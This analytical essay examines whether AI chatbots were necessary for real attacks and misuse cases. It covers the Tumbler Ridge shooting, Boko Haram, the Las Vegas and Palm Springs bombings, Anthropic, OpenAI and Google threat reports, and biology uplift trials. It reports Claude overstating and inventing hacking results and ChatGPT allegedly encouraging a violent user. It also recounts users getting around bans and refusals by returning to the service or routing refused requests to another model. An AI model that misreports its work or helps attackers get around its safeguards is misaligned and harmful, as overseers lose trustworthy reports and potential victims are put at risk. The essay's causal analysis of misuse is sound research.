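Encouragement is the only alleged help that bears directly on whether there was an attack, and it is the hardest to test because it leaves no script or repaired part to examine. An analyst would need signs that she was wavering and that she stopped after a particular conversation. One flattering answer among thousands of messages is weak evidence of that, particularly if she had asked for a piece of fiction.

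Her long-standing intent is evidence against the late help having been necessary, because she cannot have got the idea of the attack from a conversation about a magazine if she had been describing such attacks for months. It is weaker evidence against ChatGPT having been necessary at all, because much of the public evidence for her intent comes from the chats themselves. If ChatGPT fed her fantasies throughout that year, they are not independent evidence that she would have gone ahead without it. Evidence from before her first violent chat, such as old messages to friends, school records or a search history, would be much more useful.

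The closing of her first account comes close to a natural test, because it removed the suspected cause for a time. She returned to the same chatbot, whereas the fraudster in the mail-server example took a refused request to a rival within ten minutes, which suggested that a substitute was available. Her return to ChatGPT shows persistence, but it doesn't show that she could have managed without it. If someone who depended on ChatGPT would return with a probability of 0.9, and someone who merely liked using it would return with a probability of 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 in favour of dependence, which is very weak evidence. What she did between the two accounts could be stronger evidence, if the gap was more than a few hours.

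The 1,800 refusals are ambiguous too. They show that she faced the baseline, a chatbot that refuses, much of the time and didn't give up. But a count of refusals gives no information about the requests that ChatGPT granted. One correct answer about the magazine would have been enough to fix it, however many other requests had failed.

OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. It says she complained about the newer versions after several "safe-completion" responses, which answer only as far as the company's rules allow. If the full logs confirm this, an analyst could compare the pace of her planning before and after ChatGPT became less helpful. If her planning continued at the same pace, the withheld help probably wasn't necessary for the attack.

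Another person could also account for nearly everything ChatGPT is supposed to have contributed. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months and gave her advice. They also say she agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police, even after Van Rootselaar told her about the killings at home. A court has yet to test these allegations.

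If these claims are true, Van Rootselaar had a real audience as well as a chatbot that told her she would be famous. A promise to broadcast the attack seems likely to have meant more to someone who wanted notoriety than a mock encyclopedia entry did. But she might have needed both the woman and the chatbot, or either might have been enough. Analysts who treat the woman as an alternative to ChatGPT would rule out both possibilities without testing them. Messages between the two women could help separate these explanations. If Van Rootselaar passed on ChatGPT's answers for approval, the woman's help depended partly on the chatbot's. If she had settled a question with the woman before asking ChatGPT, ChatGPT's answer was probably redundant.

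If the complaint describes the logs fairly, Van Rootselaar probably used ChatGPT's help with the magazine. The public evidence doesn't prove that this help increased the number of victims. The evidence that she would not have attacked without ChatGPT is weak, and the charges against the woman in Washington state weaken it further. But nobody can rule out that possibility while the full logs and Van Rootselaar's earlier history remain largely unavailable to the public.

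### If OpenAI had called the police

Another counterfactual is that ChatGPT gave the same answers but OpenAI acted differently in June 2025. The lawsuits described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) allege that a safety team reviewed the flagged account and recommended sending the chat logs to the police. The later complaint alleges that the company rejected two such recommendations. OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold it used for contacting police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Futurism describes a disagreement between the company's leaders and its worried safety staff, and notes that the industry has no agreed threshold for reporting.

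The counterfactual in which OpenAI alerts the police is unusually easy to specify, because it changes only one decision, and OpenAI could realistically have made that decision differently. The company had already said that it considered alerting the police, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, has since apologised for its failure to do so. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the police would have had a good chance of finding her.

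The effect of a report is much harder to judge, because the attack was still eight months away. The police would have had to take the report seriously, identify her, and do something effective, such as removing weapons or getting her treatment. The effect would then have had to last until February. As an invented example, if each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, the report would have had a 41% chance of preventing the attack. At 50% each, the chance would have been 6%.

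Investigators could use records to narrow the range of possible outcomes. They could find out what the Royal Canadian Mounted Police did with similar reports about other teenagers, what they already knew about the attacker, and whether they had legal grounds to search the house. Even if a police visit had not prevented the attack, it might have led her to delay it or to hide her plans from everyone.

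Even with a 41% chance of success, a report would more likely than not have failed, so not reporting does not pass the "but for" test on the balance of probabilities. But a 41% chance of saving eight lives is a large change in the odds. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to take that chance is a separate question for the courts.

The two counterfactuals can be completely independent. If ChatGPT had refused every request, it would have given Van Rootselaar no help, but OpenAI would still have had her messages, and the decision about the police would have been much the same. If many of the 1,800 refusals that OpenAI cites in its defence were of violent requests, they also gave the company many opportunities to notice her, though some would have come after the June review.

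Imagining the case without ChatGPT removes both the help and the warning. She might then have planned the attack with web searches that nobody reviewed. To judge the effect of the help alone, an analyst should therefore imagine a chatbot that refuses.

The woman in Washington state allegedly had a better chance to prevent the school attack than OpenAI did. Prosecutors say she knew about the first killings while the attack was still under way. If so, her call would have reported a definite crime by a named person, with far fewer steps between the call and the outcome. How much the call could have changed depends mainly on how many minutes were left.

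### The trench in Nigeria

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how Boko Haram uses AI. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in Nigeria whose insurgency has killed about 43,000 people. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members came from both main factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

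A former ISWAP commander described an assault on a military base that failed when the attackers' motorcycles reached a defensive trench. "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," the commander says in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. "We used AI to learn how to do this." The fighters practised and could make the jump in the next attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) adds that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump.

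The outcome to explain is that ISWAP's riders crossed the trench in their next assault. The causal chain has five steps, and AI is supposed to have supplied one of them.

| Link | What reportedly supplied it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle | A trench that had stopped an earlier assault | Testimony |
| The idea | A film | Testimony |
| The method | A chatbot | Testimony, with no chat log |
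| The skill | Practice, in which 18 died and eight succeeded | Testimony |
| The crossing | The riders who had learned to jump | Testimony, and perhaps one official account |

The order of events passes the hoop tests, because the fighters failed, consulted a chatbot, practised and then succeeded. But this sequence doesn't show how good the chatbot's answer was, and the deaths give some reason to doubt it. If nobody else took part in the training, 18 of 26 riders (69%) died. The advice may have been sound and the jump simply very dangerous, or the advice may have been poor and the eight survivors worked out the technique by watching the others fail. Another former member told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the training for the trench seems to have involved a great deal of trial and error.

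To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would want the chatbot's answer and an account of what the riders changed between the first jump and the last successful one. Much of the credit should go to the chatbot if the final technique matched its answer, and more should go to practice if the riders had changed the technique after every few deaths.

The last link may have some outside support. The editor of the AI Incident Database suggests that the successful crossing was part of an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024. Kayode (2024), in *Gov Zulum salutes the military over decisive defense of Kukawa*, reported a government statement that insurgents on motorcycles had crossed defensive trenches there. The statement doesn't mention AI or jumping, and riders can cross a trench in other ways. The match is therefore straw-in-the-wind evidence. It is more likely if the commander's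 story is true, but it could also occur if the story is false, because Boko Haram often attacks on motorcycles and many Nigerian bases have trenches.

If the editor is right about Kukawa, the finding depends on which outcome is assessed. The riders got across, but the army and air force drove them back and killed many of them. AI may have helped with the crossing, but the assault failed. A report that AI helped jihadists "breach" a base would be defensible, though readers could easily think the jihadists had captured the base.

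Whether AI was necessary depends on what else the fighters could have used. They already had the idea, and instructions for jumping a motorcycle are public and give a chatbot no obvious reason to refuse. ISWAP also had internet access, foreign trainers and many riders, 18 of whom it lost. It could probably have learned the jump another way, though perhaps not in time for the next assault. ISWAP probably used AI for the method, if the commander's account is accurate, but it probably didn't need AI to cross the trench eventually.

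### What former fighters can establish

Juelich's study claims less than some of the headlines about it. According to HSToday, the study neither measures how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities nor claims that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes a stronger-sounding passage, which says that several AI-related improvements together enabled complex operations that would be impossible "with any single enhancement alone". That passage is consistent with HSToday's account, because needing several improvements at once doesn't show that the group could have got them only from AI.

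Other parts of the study offer better evidence about substitutes for AI than the trench example does. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich explained that when Boko Haram captured an unfamiliar weapon, commanders used to ask contacts in the Islamic State network and wait for a reply or for a trainer to arrive. Later they typed the model into a chatbot and learned at once how to maintain it. The interviewees themselves described the baseline, which was a human helper who could do the job but took longer. Commanders therefore needed AI to get the information quickly, but apparently could have obtained it without AI.

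The group's work on armed drones comes closer to suggesting that AI was necessary. Members had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help, but they told Juelich that AI's specific answers ultimately let them master the problem. Repeated failure followed by success is good evidence. But the foreign help overlapped with the use of AI, so members may have credited AI, the last source they consulted, with what they had learned from all their sources.

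Armed drones were new to ISWAP, though not to warfare. Juelich argues that people set the bar too high when they ask whether AI gives terrorists "new" capabilities. That is a fair point, because a finding about one group should compare what the group can do now with what it could do before.

Former members can report that an assault failed, that someone consulted a chatbot, and that fighters died during practice, but they are much less able to say what would have happened without the chatbot. Many of them may not have seen its answers, because both factions restricted access. Ordinary fighters sent questions to commanders or special AI units, which sent answers back, so a fighter who says "AI told us" may be repeating what a commander said.

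The commanders had reasons to credit AI. Foreign trainers had come to teach them to use it, bringing laptops and paid subscriptions, and enthusiasm for it was strong. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, people rarely mentioned an AI that had influenced them. Boko Haram's fighters could well have made the opposite error, crediting AI for something they had learned through practice.

The 57 interviews are good evidence that AI use was widespread, since many people from rival factions described it. But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* attributes the trench account to a single former commander. The number of interviews adds little to the evidence for that account unless others who were there told the same story separately.

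Some outside evidence supports the general picture. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews fit what Klein's own research had begun to uncover (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are imperfect alone but could become very valuable when combined with company data and intelligence reports (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). For the trench, the most useful addition would be a provider's log showing that someone asked the question about motorcycles between the two assaults.

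Success on the battlefield also has many causes. Juelich acknowledges that confounding variables (other things that changed at the same time) make it hard to attribute a group's growing strength to AI. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University, guessed in the same podcast that AI improves established groups' performance by 5% or 10% in various activities, and perhaps 20% in some.

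Small improvements of this kind are weak evidence that AI was necessary for any one attack. Suppose AI raised a group's chance of success from 50% to 55%, a 10% relative improvement, and never caused an attack to fail. Five of every 55 successful attacks would then have failed without AI. The chance that AI was necessary for any given success would be about 9%, even though AI had made the group more dangerous.

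### Two explosions and the public-information defence

Mother Jones lists a Las Vegas bombing among the publicly known cases in which attackers allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel, and the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries.

Las Vegas police released some of the questions he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

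Both statements could be true, since the sheriff was talking about whether Livelsberger used the chatbot and the company about whether the information was available elsewhere. The police evidence shows that he asked relevant questions before the explosion, so the claim that he used the chatbot to build the device passes a hoop test. A feature of the device that he took from one of its answers would be a smoking gun. Without that evidence, it remains possible that he asked out of caution and then built what he had already intended to build.

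OpenAI's argument is stronger for Livelsberger than it would be for most people, who might not have been able to use the public information. He was an experienced soldier, and a search engine could probably have helped with his questions. If the outcome is defined as an explosion outside the hotel that day, ChatGPT was probably not necessary for it. This judgment rests mainly on his skill, and it could be different if an untrained teenager had received the same answers.

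The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 again raises the question of an accomplice. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, died in the explosion. Federal prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed him researching explosives. They also charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying a large quantity of the main ingredient, and said Park had spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home, experimenting with him in the garage. Park died in custody the following month, so no jury weighed the evidence.

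Suppose the outcome is a bomb of that size on that date. A chatbot could have supplied instructions but not the material. If the charges were accurate and Bartkus could not have bought the same quantity without Park, Park's deliveries pass a test for necessity that the chatbot fails. The chatbot's part is harder to establish because Bartkus may have learned the method from it, from Park, from the web or from their experiments. The chat records alone are nearly as likely under any of these explanations, so they support a finding that Bartkus consulted AI, but not yet that he used its answers to build the bomb.

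## What do the tests show in the operations that AI companies report?

In the Tumbler Ridge and Boko Haram cases, outsiders had at most fragments of what the chatbot wrote. AI companies can read far more of what their own models wrote for an attacker, and some publish their conclusions. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to measure uplift in individual cases by speed, scale and depth, each of which has to be judged against a baseline.

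| Part of uplift | What Anthropic observed with AI | What a comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same criminals took before they used AI |
| Scale | One activist got inside at least 14 organisations | How many organisations that person could have entered without AI |
| Depth | Russian-linked spies spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software | Whether their own engineers could have done it, and how fast |

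Anthropic gives fairly precise figures for the operations that used AI, but for comparison it mostly offers a general statement that "even just a year ago" such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge. It doesn't support this baseline of a human expert team with figures from earlier campaigns. The baseline also means different things for different attackers, because a state can usually assemble such a team and a lone activist usually can't.

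### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* blurs this difference by opening with a description of breaches of at least 30 organisations.

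The evidence that the hackers used AI is about as strong as such evidence can be, because Claude Code runs commands itself and its log records much of the attack directly. In the mail-server theft, by contrast, investigators had to show that the fraudster took a script from the chat and ran it.

The evidence is weakest on whether the commands led to the outcome. Claude often overstated what it had found, sometimes listing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. A log entry reporting a successful theft therefore needs confirmation from the victim's side. Anthropic says it validated the successful break-ins but doesn't explain how.

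Whether the hackers needed Claude depends on who else could have done the work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that it would have taken about ten people without Claude. This is an unusually definite baseline, but Klein didn't explain the estimate. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and found evidence that the hackers passed their access to additional teams after the first break-ins, so they could probably have found ten people. On an informal grading, which is not Anthropic's, there is weak evidence that the break-ins depended on AI, and moderate evidence that so few people needed it to attack so many targets at once.

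Outside researchers also asked whether ordinary software could have done the same work. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source tools, which Claude operated for them. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

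Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they had private ones, and suspected the hackers wanted publicity. If one of those private models was good enough, they could have used it instead of Claude, even if they needed AI for the operation.

Critics also complained that Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack. Without these, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organisations can't check whether the same hackers attacked them, so the "handful" may be an undercount. Klein replied that Anthropic shares such details privately.

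Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which suggests that the humans mattered more than the headlines implied. A system that needed little supervision could have run all night. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because people can also switch off a system that could have run without them.

### Why AI's share of the work is not uplift

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign. The percentage describes how the work was divided, which doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had been unavailable.

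In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude's work made up at least 86% of the total time. If a skilled person with ordinary tools would have needed three hours, Claude saved nearly three hours of human labour but may not have made the break-in any faster.

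AI can also do the same share of the work in two attacks but provide very different amounts of uplift. In a hypothetical attack made up of 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour, AI does 85 tasks and the hackers spend 15 hours on the rest. If ordinary software could have done none of those 85, the hackers would have worked 100 hours without AI, so AI multiplied their output per hour by 6.7. If ordinary software could have done 80 of them, the hackers would have worked 20 hours without AI, so AI multiplied their output per hour by only 1.3.

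The time spent preparing the AI matters as well. Klein said that the hardest part of GTG-1002 was building the framework, the software that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results, and that people had to build it. In the version of the example where ordinary software is no help, if building the framework took 850 hours, AI would save the hackers time only if they attacked more than ten targets. At 30 targets they would spend 1,300 hours with AI and 3,000 without it, so the uplift would be 2.3 instead of 6.7. Later attackers may avoid most of this work, because Anthropic found several groups in 2026 using free attack frameworks that do much the same job.

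The speed of the AI's requests rules out manual hacking but not conventional automation. Anthropic first wrote in its shorter account of the campaign that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, but ordinary scanning programs easily exceed that rate.

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic similarly described autonomy and harm as "separate axes". A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in that report.

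### A criminal network and a lone activist

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and demanding payment to keep it private. Anthropic disrupted several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

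Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime existed before AI, and argues that AI has increased its scale and severity. An analyst could test that claim against the collective's earlier break-ins by comparing how long they took and how many victims it handled at once. Anthropic's case study doesn't make that comparison, which would be imperfect because the affiliates seem to work separately and with their own tools.

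The affiliates seem to have needed more help from AI once they were inside a victim's systems than they did to get in. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing scanning program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. This search and a similar one gave the affiliate access to most of their confirmed victims. Much of this work could probably have run without AI, although AI may have helped to build it. Once inside, Anthropic reports, operators often didn't understand a victim's systems and left the AI to work out where the valuable data was. This is better evidence that they depended on AI than the 34 hours is, because a simple copying program can also move a lot of data quickly.

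The evidence that AI was necessary is stronger in GTG-50029. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist got inside at least 14 of them.

The activist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites. The attack then worked on at least four sites. The claim that AI contributed passes the hoop tests, because the obstacle, the help and the success came in the right order. Nobody seems to have published this attack, which weakens the usual objection that the information was public anyway. But if the activist found the weakness and Claude only wrote the code, another programmer could have taken Claude's place.

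Other details suggest that the activist had some skill and some alternatives. They ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys, which they found with a scanner they had built. They must have built that scanner without AI, unless they already had access to AI some other way. They also used several AI models to check one another's findings, so they might still have had AI without Claude. There is moderate evidence that the activist needed AI to break into so many organisations in that time, and weak evidence that they needed Claude in particular.

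The same uplift can lead to different findings about necessity, as GTG-1002 and the activist show. If AI did the work of ten people in both campaigns, it saved the state behind GTG-1002 some salaries, but the activist could probably never have hired that many people.

### Users who seemed unable to work alone

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) comes close to claiming that AI was necessary in two cases. In the first, a UK-based seller of ransomware kits, priced at $400 to $1,200, apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. In the second, North Korean operatives used false identities to hold remote programming jobs at Western technology companies, though according to Anthropic they couldn't write basic code or professional messages without help.

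Anthropic gives a baseline for the North Korean case. Earlier operatives trained for years at elite universities, which limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic's examples also include elementary questions, such as how to check whether a programming language is installed and what a smiley means. A capable programmer who delegated everything to the AI might leave a similar log, but would hardly need to ask such questions. However, Anthropic labels the examples as simulated, so readers can't assess what the operatives actually wrote.

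Many of these people probably needed Claude to keep their jobs, unless another chatbot would have sufficed. It is less clear that North Korea needed Claude to fill any particular job, because the regime could have sent someone it had trained. But AI plausibly increased the number of jobs the regime could fill at once.

How much the ransomware seller depended on Claude is harder to judge without something the seller wrote before using it. Even if the seller couldn't have made the product alone, the buyers could perhaps have bought ransomware from someone else. Claude may therefore have been necessary for this seller's business but not for any attack.

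The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The timing is strong evidence that someone took the code out of the chat. But the developer knew well how Windows works, so they might have written something similar themselves, more slowly.

### The bird flu research

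Anthropic reached a much more modest conclusion about a researcher outside the United States who used Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic bird flu strains adapt to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also create one. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm, so this may not have been a misuse incident.

The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and the help "primarily clerical". It bases this mainly on its staff's detailed review of the exchanges and on which models the researcher could use. Its safeguards had kept the researcher on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which it considers incapable of expert-level biology.

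"Clerical" describes editing a manuscript well, but it is a poorer fit for other help that Anthropic lists, such as designing studies and prioritising experiments. The inference from the models' general ability is also uncertain, because an expert who can recognise bad suggestions may still benefit from a weak model's occasional good one.

Anthropic's only explicit comparison is with its own stronger models, which it thinks would have given substantially more help. This doesn't show how much the researcher gained compared with having no AI. The plan was also at a very early stage, so if uplift means additional harm, as Anthropic defines it, there was little to measure yet, however much the researcher had learned.

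The better argument for limited uplift is that the researcher would very likely have planned the research without Claude. The researcher worked in a credible institution, knew the field and probably had access to virus samples. To test this argument, an analyst could compare drafts of the plan from before and after Claude's suggestions, and ask colleagues which experiments the researcher had already planned.

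In another of Anthropic's cases, the AI's help is harder to call clerical. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. In about an hour, the model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. Anthropic's safeguards allowed this because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. There is no baseline for how long the applicant would have taken alone, or whether they would have come up with the same hypothesis.

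### Bans and refusals as natural experiments

The bans and refusals in company reports, like the closing of Van Rootselaar's first account, are partial natural experiments, meaning events that resemble an experiment though nobody designed them as one. They are only partial because companies don't choose whom to ban or refuse at random and often can't see what those users do afterwards.

| What the company did | What happened next | What it suggests |
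|---|---|---|
| Anthropic banned two accounts of a North Korean hacking campaign before they sent any requests | The hackers abandoned their other two accounts, and the campaign went on to hit over 140 victims | The campaign could do without Claude |
| Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude | The operator was back within days | The ban was easy to get around |
| Anthropic's safeguards blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models | The bird flu researcher used weaker models for weeks | The weaker models were still useful for some tasks |
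| ChatGPT refused to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister | The user also had it edit reports on other covert operations | A refusal of one task leaves related help available |

The North Korean campaign, which targeted software developers with fake job offers, is the closest to a clean test. Its operators opened four accounts on 22 October 2024 and, as far as Anthropic knows, never got an answer from Claude. They still developed new malware, and outside researchers later counted the victims. Claude was therefore probably not necessary for a campaign of that size. But the operators may have used another company's model, so the case doesn't show that they could do without AI. It also doesn't show how many victims there would have been if the accounts had stayed open.

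The virologists' platform offers more direct evidence about substitutes for Claude. Anthropic began investigating after its safeguards blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. The platform's developer had already built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After the May 2026 ban, the developer extended the fallback to steer biology questions away from Claude altogether, and Claude wrote much of the code.

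This shows that a substitute existed and that the developer thought it worth using, but not that the other model's answers were as good. The research continued, and Claude kept providing editorial help. The operator's quick return shows demand for Claude, but the platform may have needed it mainly for programming and editing. Estimates of the ban's effect should therefore treat the biology, the code and the writing separately.

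The Japanese case is less informative. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. If the user later asked for help with a status report on the same campaign, that would be good evidence that the campaign had gone ahead without a plan from ChatGPT. But another model could still have supplied one, and OpenAI notes that this operator used more than one model.

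### How OpenAI and Google describe new capability

OpenAI found in 2025 that its models had not given attackers "novel capabilities", meaning the ability to do something that nobody could do before. Anthropic instead asks whether AI let a particular attacker do more. An incident can meet Anthropic's standard without meeting OpenAI's, and Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. OpenAI was also judging 2025 models, so its finding doesn't show what the models of late 2026 add.

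A large operation may owe little to AI, as one of OpenAI's more recent cases illustrates. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company rated a Russian propaganda operation in Latin America as Category 5 on a six-category scale of how widely an operation spreads. This was the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make the propaganda. The operation may have had a large effect, while ChatGPT perhaps only reduced its staff's paperwork.

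In February 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI's benefit to attackers as "productivity gains". The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and that Google had high confidence an AI model had helped them find and exploit it.

Google reached this conclusion without any chat log, and it doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It relied on traces in the code, including textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. The score is close to a smoking gun for the use of AI, because a criminal has little reason to make one up. But it is better evidence that AI wrote the code than that AI discovered the flaw. Google argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of faulty logic and that conventional scanners tend to miss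 it. That is evidence that a conventional scanner would have missed the flaw, but not that a skilled human reader would have.

In the same edition, Google judged that a North Korean group had used thousands of repetitive requests to build an arsenal of attacks that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Google thus claimed that the group needed AI to work at that scale, but it didn't estimate how many people the work would have taken without AI. It was much more cautious about propaganda, where it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities".

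By November 2026 Google had raised its assessment of the threat to "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human involved. Like the 80% to 90% figure for GTG-1002, this rating measures how much of the work AI does. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a news story for The Hill, quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that the attacks don't use "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale".

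### How far to trust a company's judgement

AI companies have commercial and political reasons to present these cases in particular ways. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its September 2026 report, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

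These interests can conflict, because a company may want its models to look powerful, its safeguards to look effective and its responsibility for any harm to look small. The account of GTG-1002 makes Claude look powerful, and the bird flu judgement makes the safeguards look effective. Anthropic's more embarrassing disclosures, such as that Claude invented results and that the virologists' platform returned within days of the ban, probably deserve more trust.

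Even honest investigators would have only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it can no longer observe a propaganda operation once it goes live, and from then on relies on public reporting and other companies' data. In a hacking case, it may also miss what the attackers did by hand.

Outside sources usually confirm the outcome of an attack but not AI's part in it. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to the Russian-linked spies in its report. This supports Anthropic's account of the attacks but doesn't show that the spies needed AI. Security firms that investigated the spies before they adopted AI may have the best evidence on that question. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the spies to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that such firms have followed for years. Anthropic says the group has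 now handed AI the job of replacing malware that defenders have detected. The firms' records could show how quickly the group did this without AI.

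## What do controlled uplift studies measure, and what do they say about one incident?

Company reports describe what attackers did with AI, but rarely what the same attackers did without it. Uplift studies provide a comparison with and without AI by experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to do the same task with AI or with a baseline such as web search, then compare how many in each group succeed.

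Random assignment spreads traits such as skill and determination roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results between large groups probably comes from the AI. If people could choose their own group, those who chose AI might also be more skilled or determined, and nobody could separate the AI's effect from the effect of those traits.

Researchers can't let participants cause real harm, so they use a substitute task, such as producing a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. The result is evidence about real attacks only if the task is difficult in the same ways. In early studies published in 2024, RAND and OpenAI had people plan and look up information, which didn't show how much AI would help someone carry out a plan.

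### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices with hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the web and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the web. Neither group could email or message anyone for help.

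The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they use harmless materials. Participants received goals without instructions and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus.

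Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. The published differences and ratios imply these completion rates:

| Task | With AI | Web only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
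| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Each interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. All six include zero, so chance could explain every difference in the table. But most also include effects large enough to worry about. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

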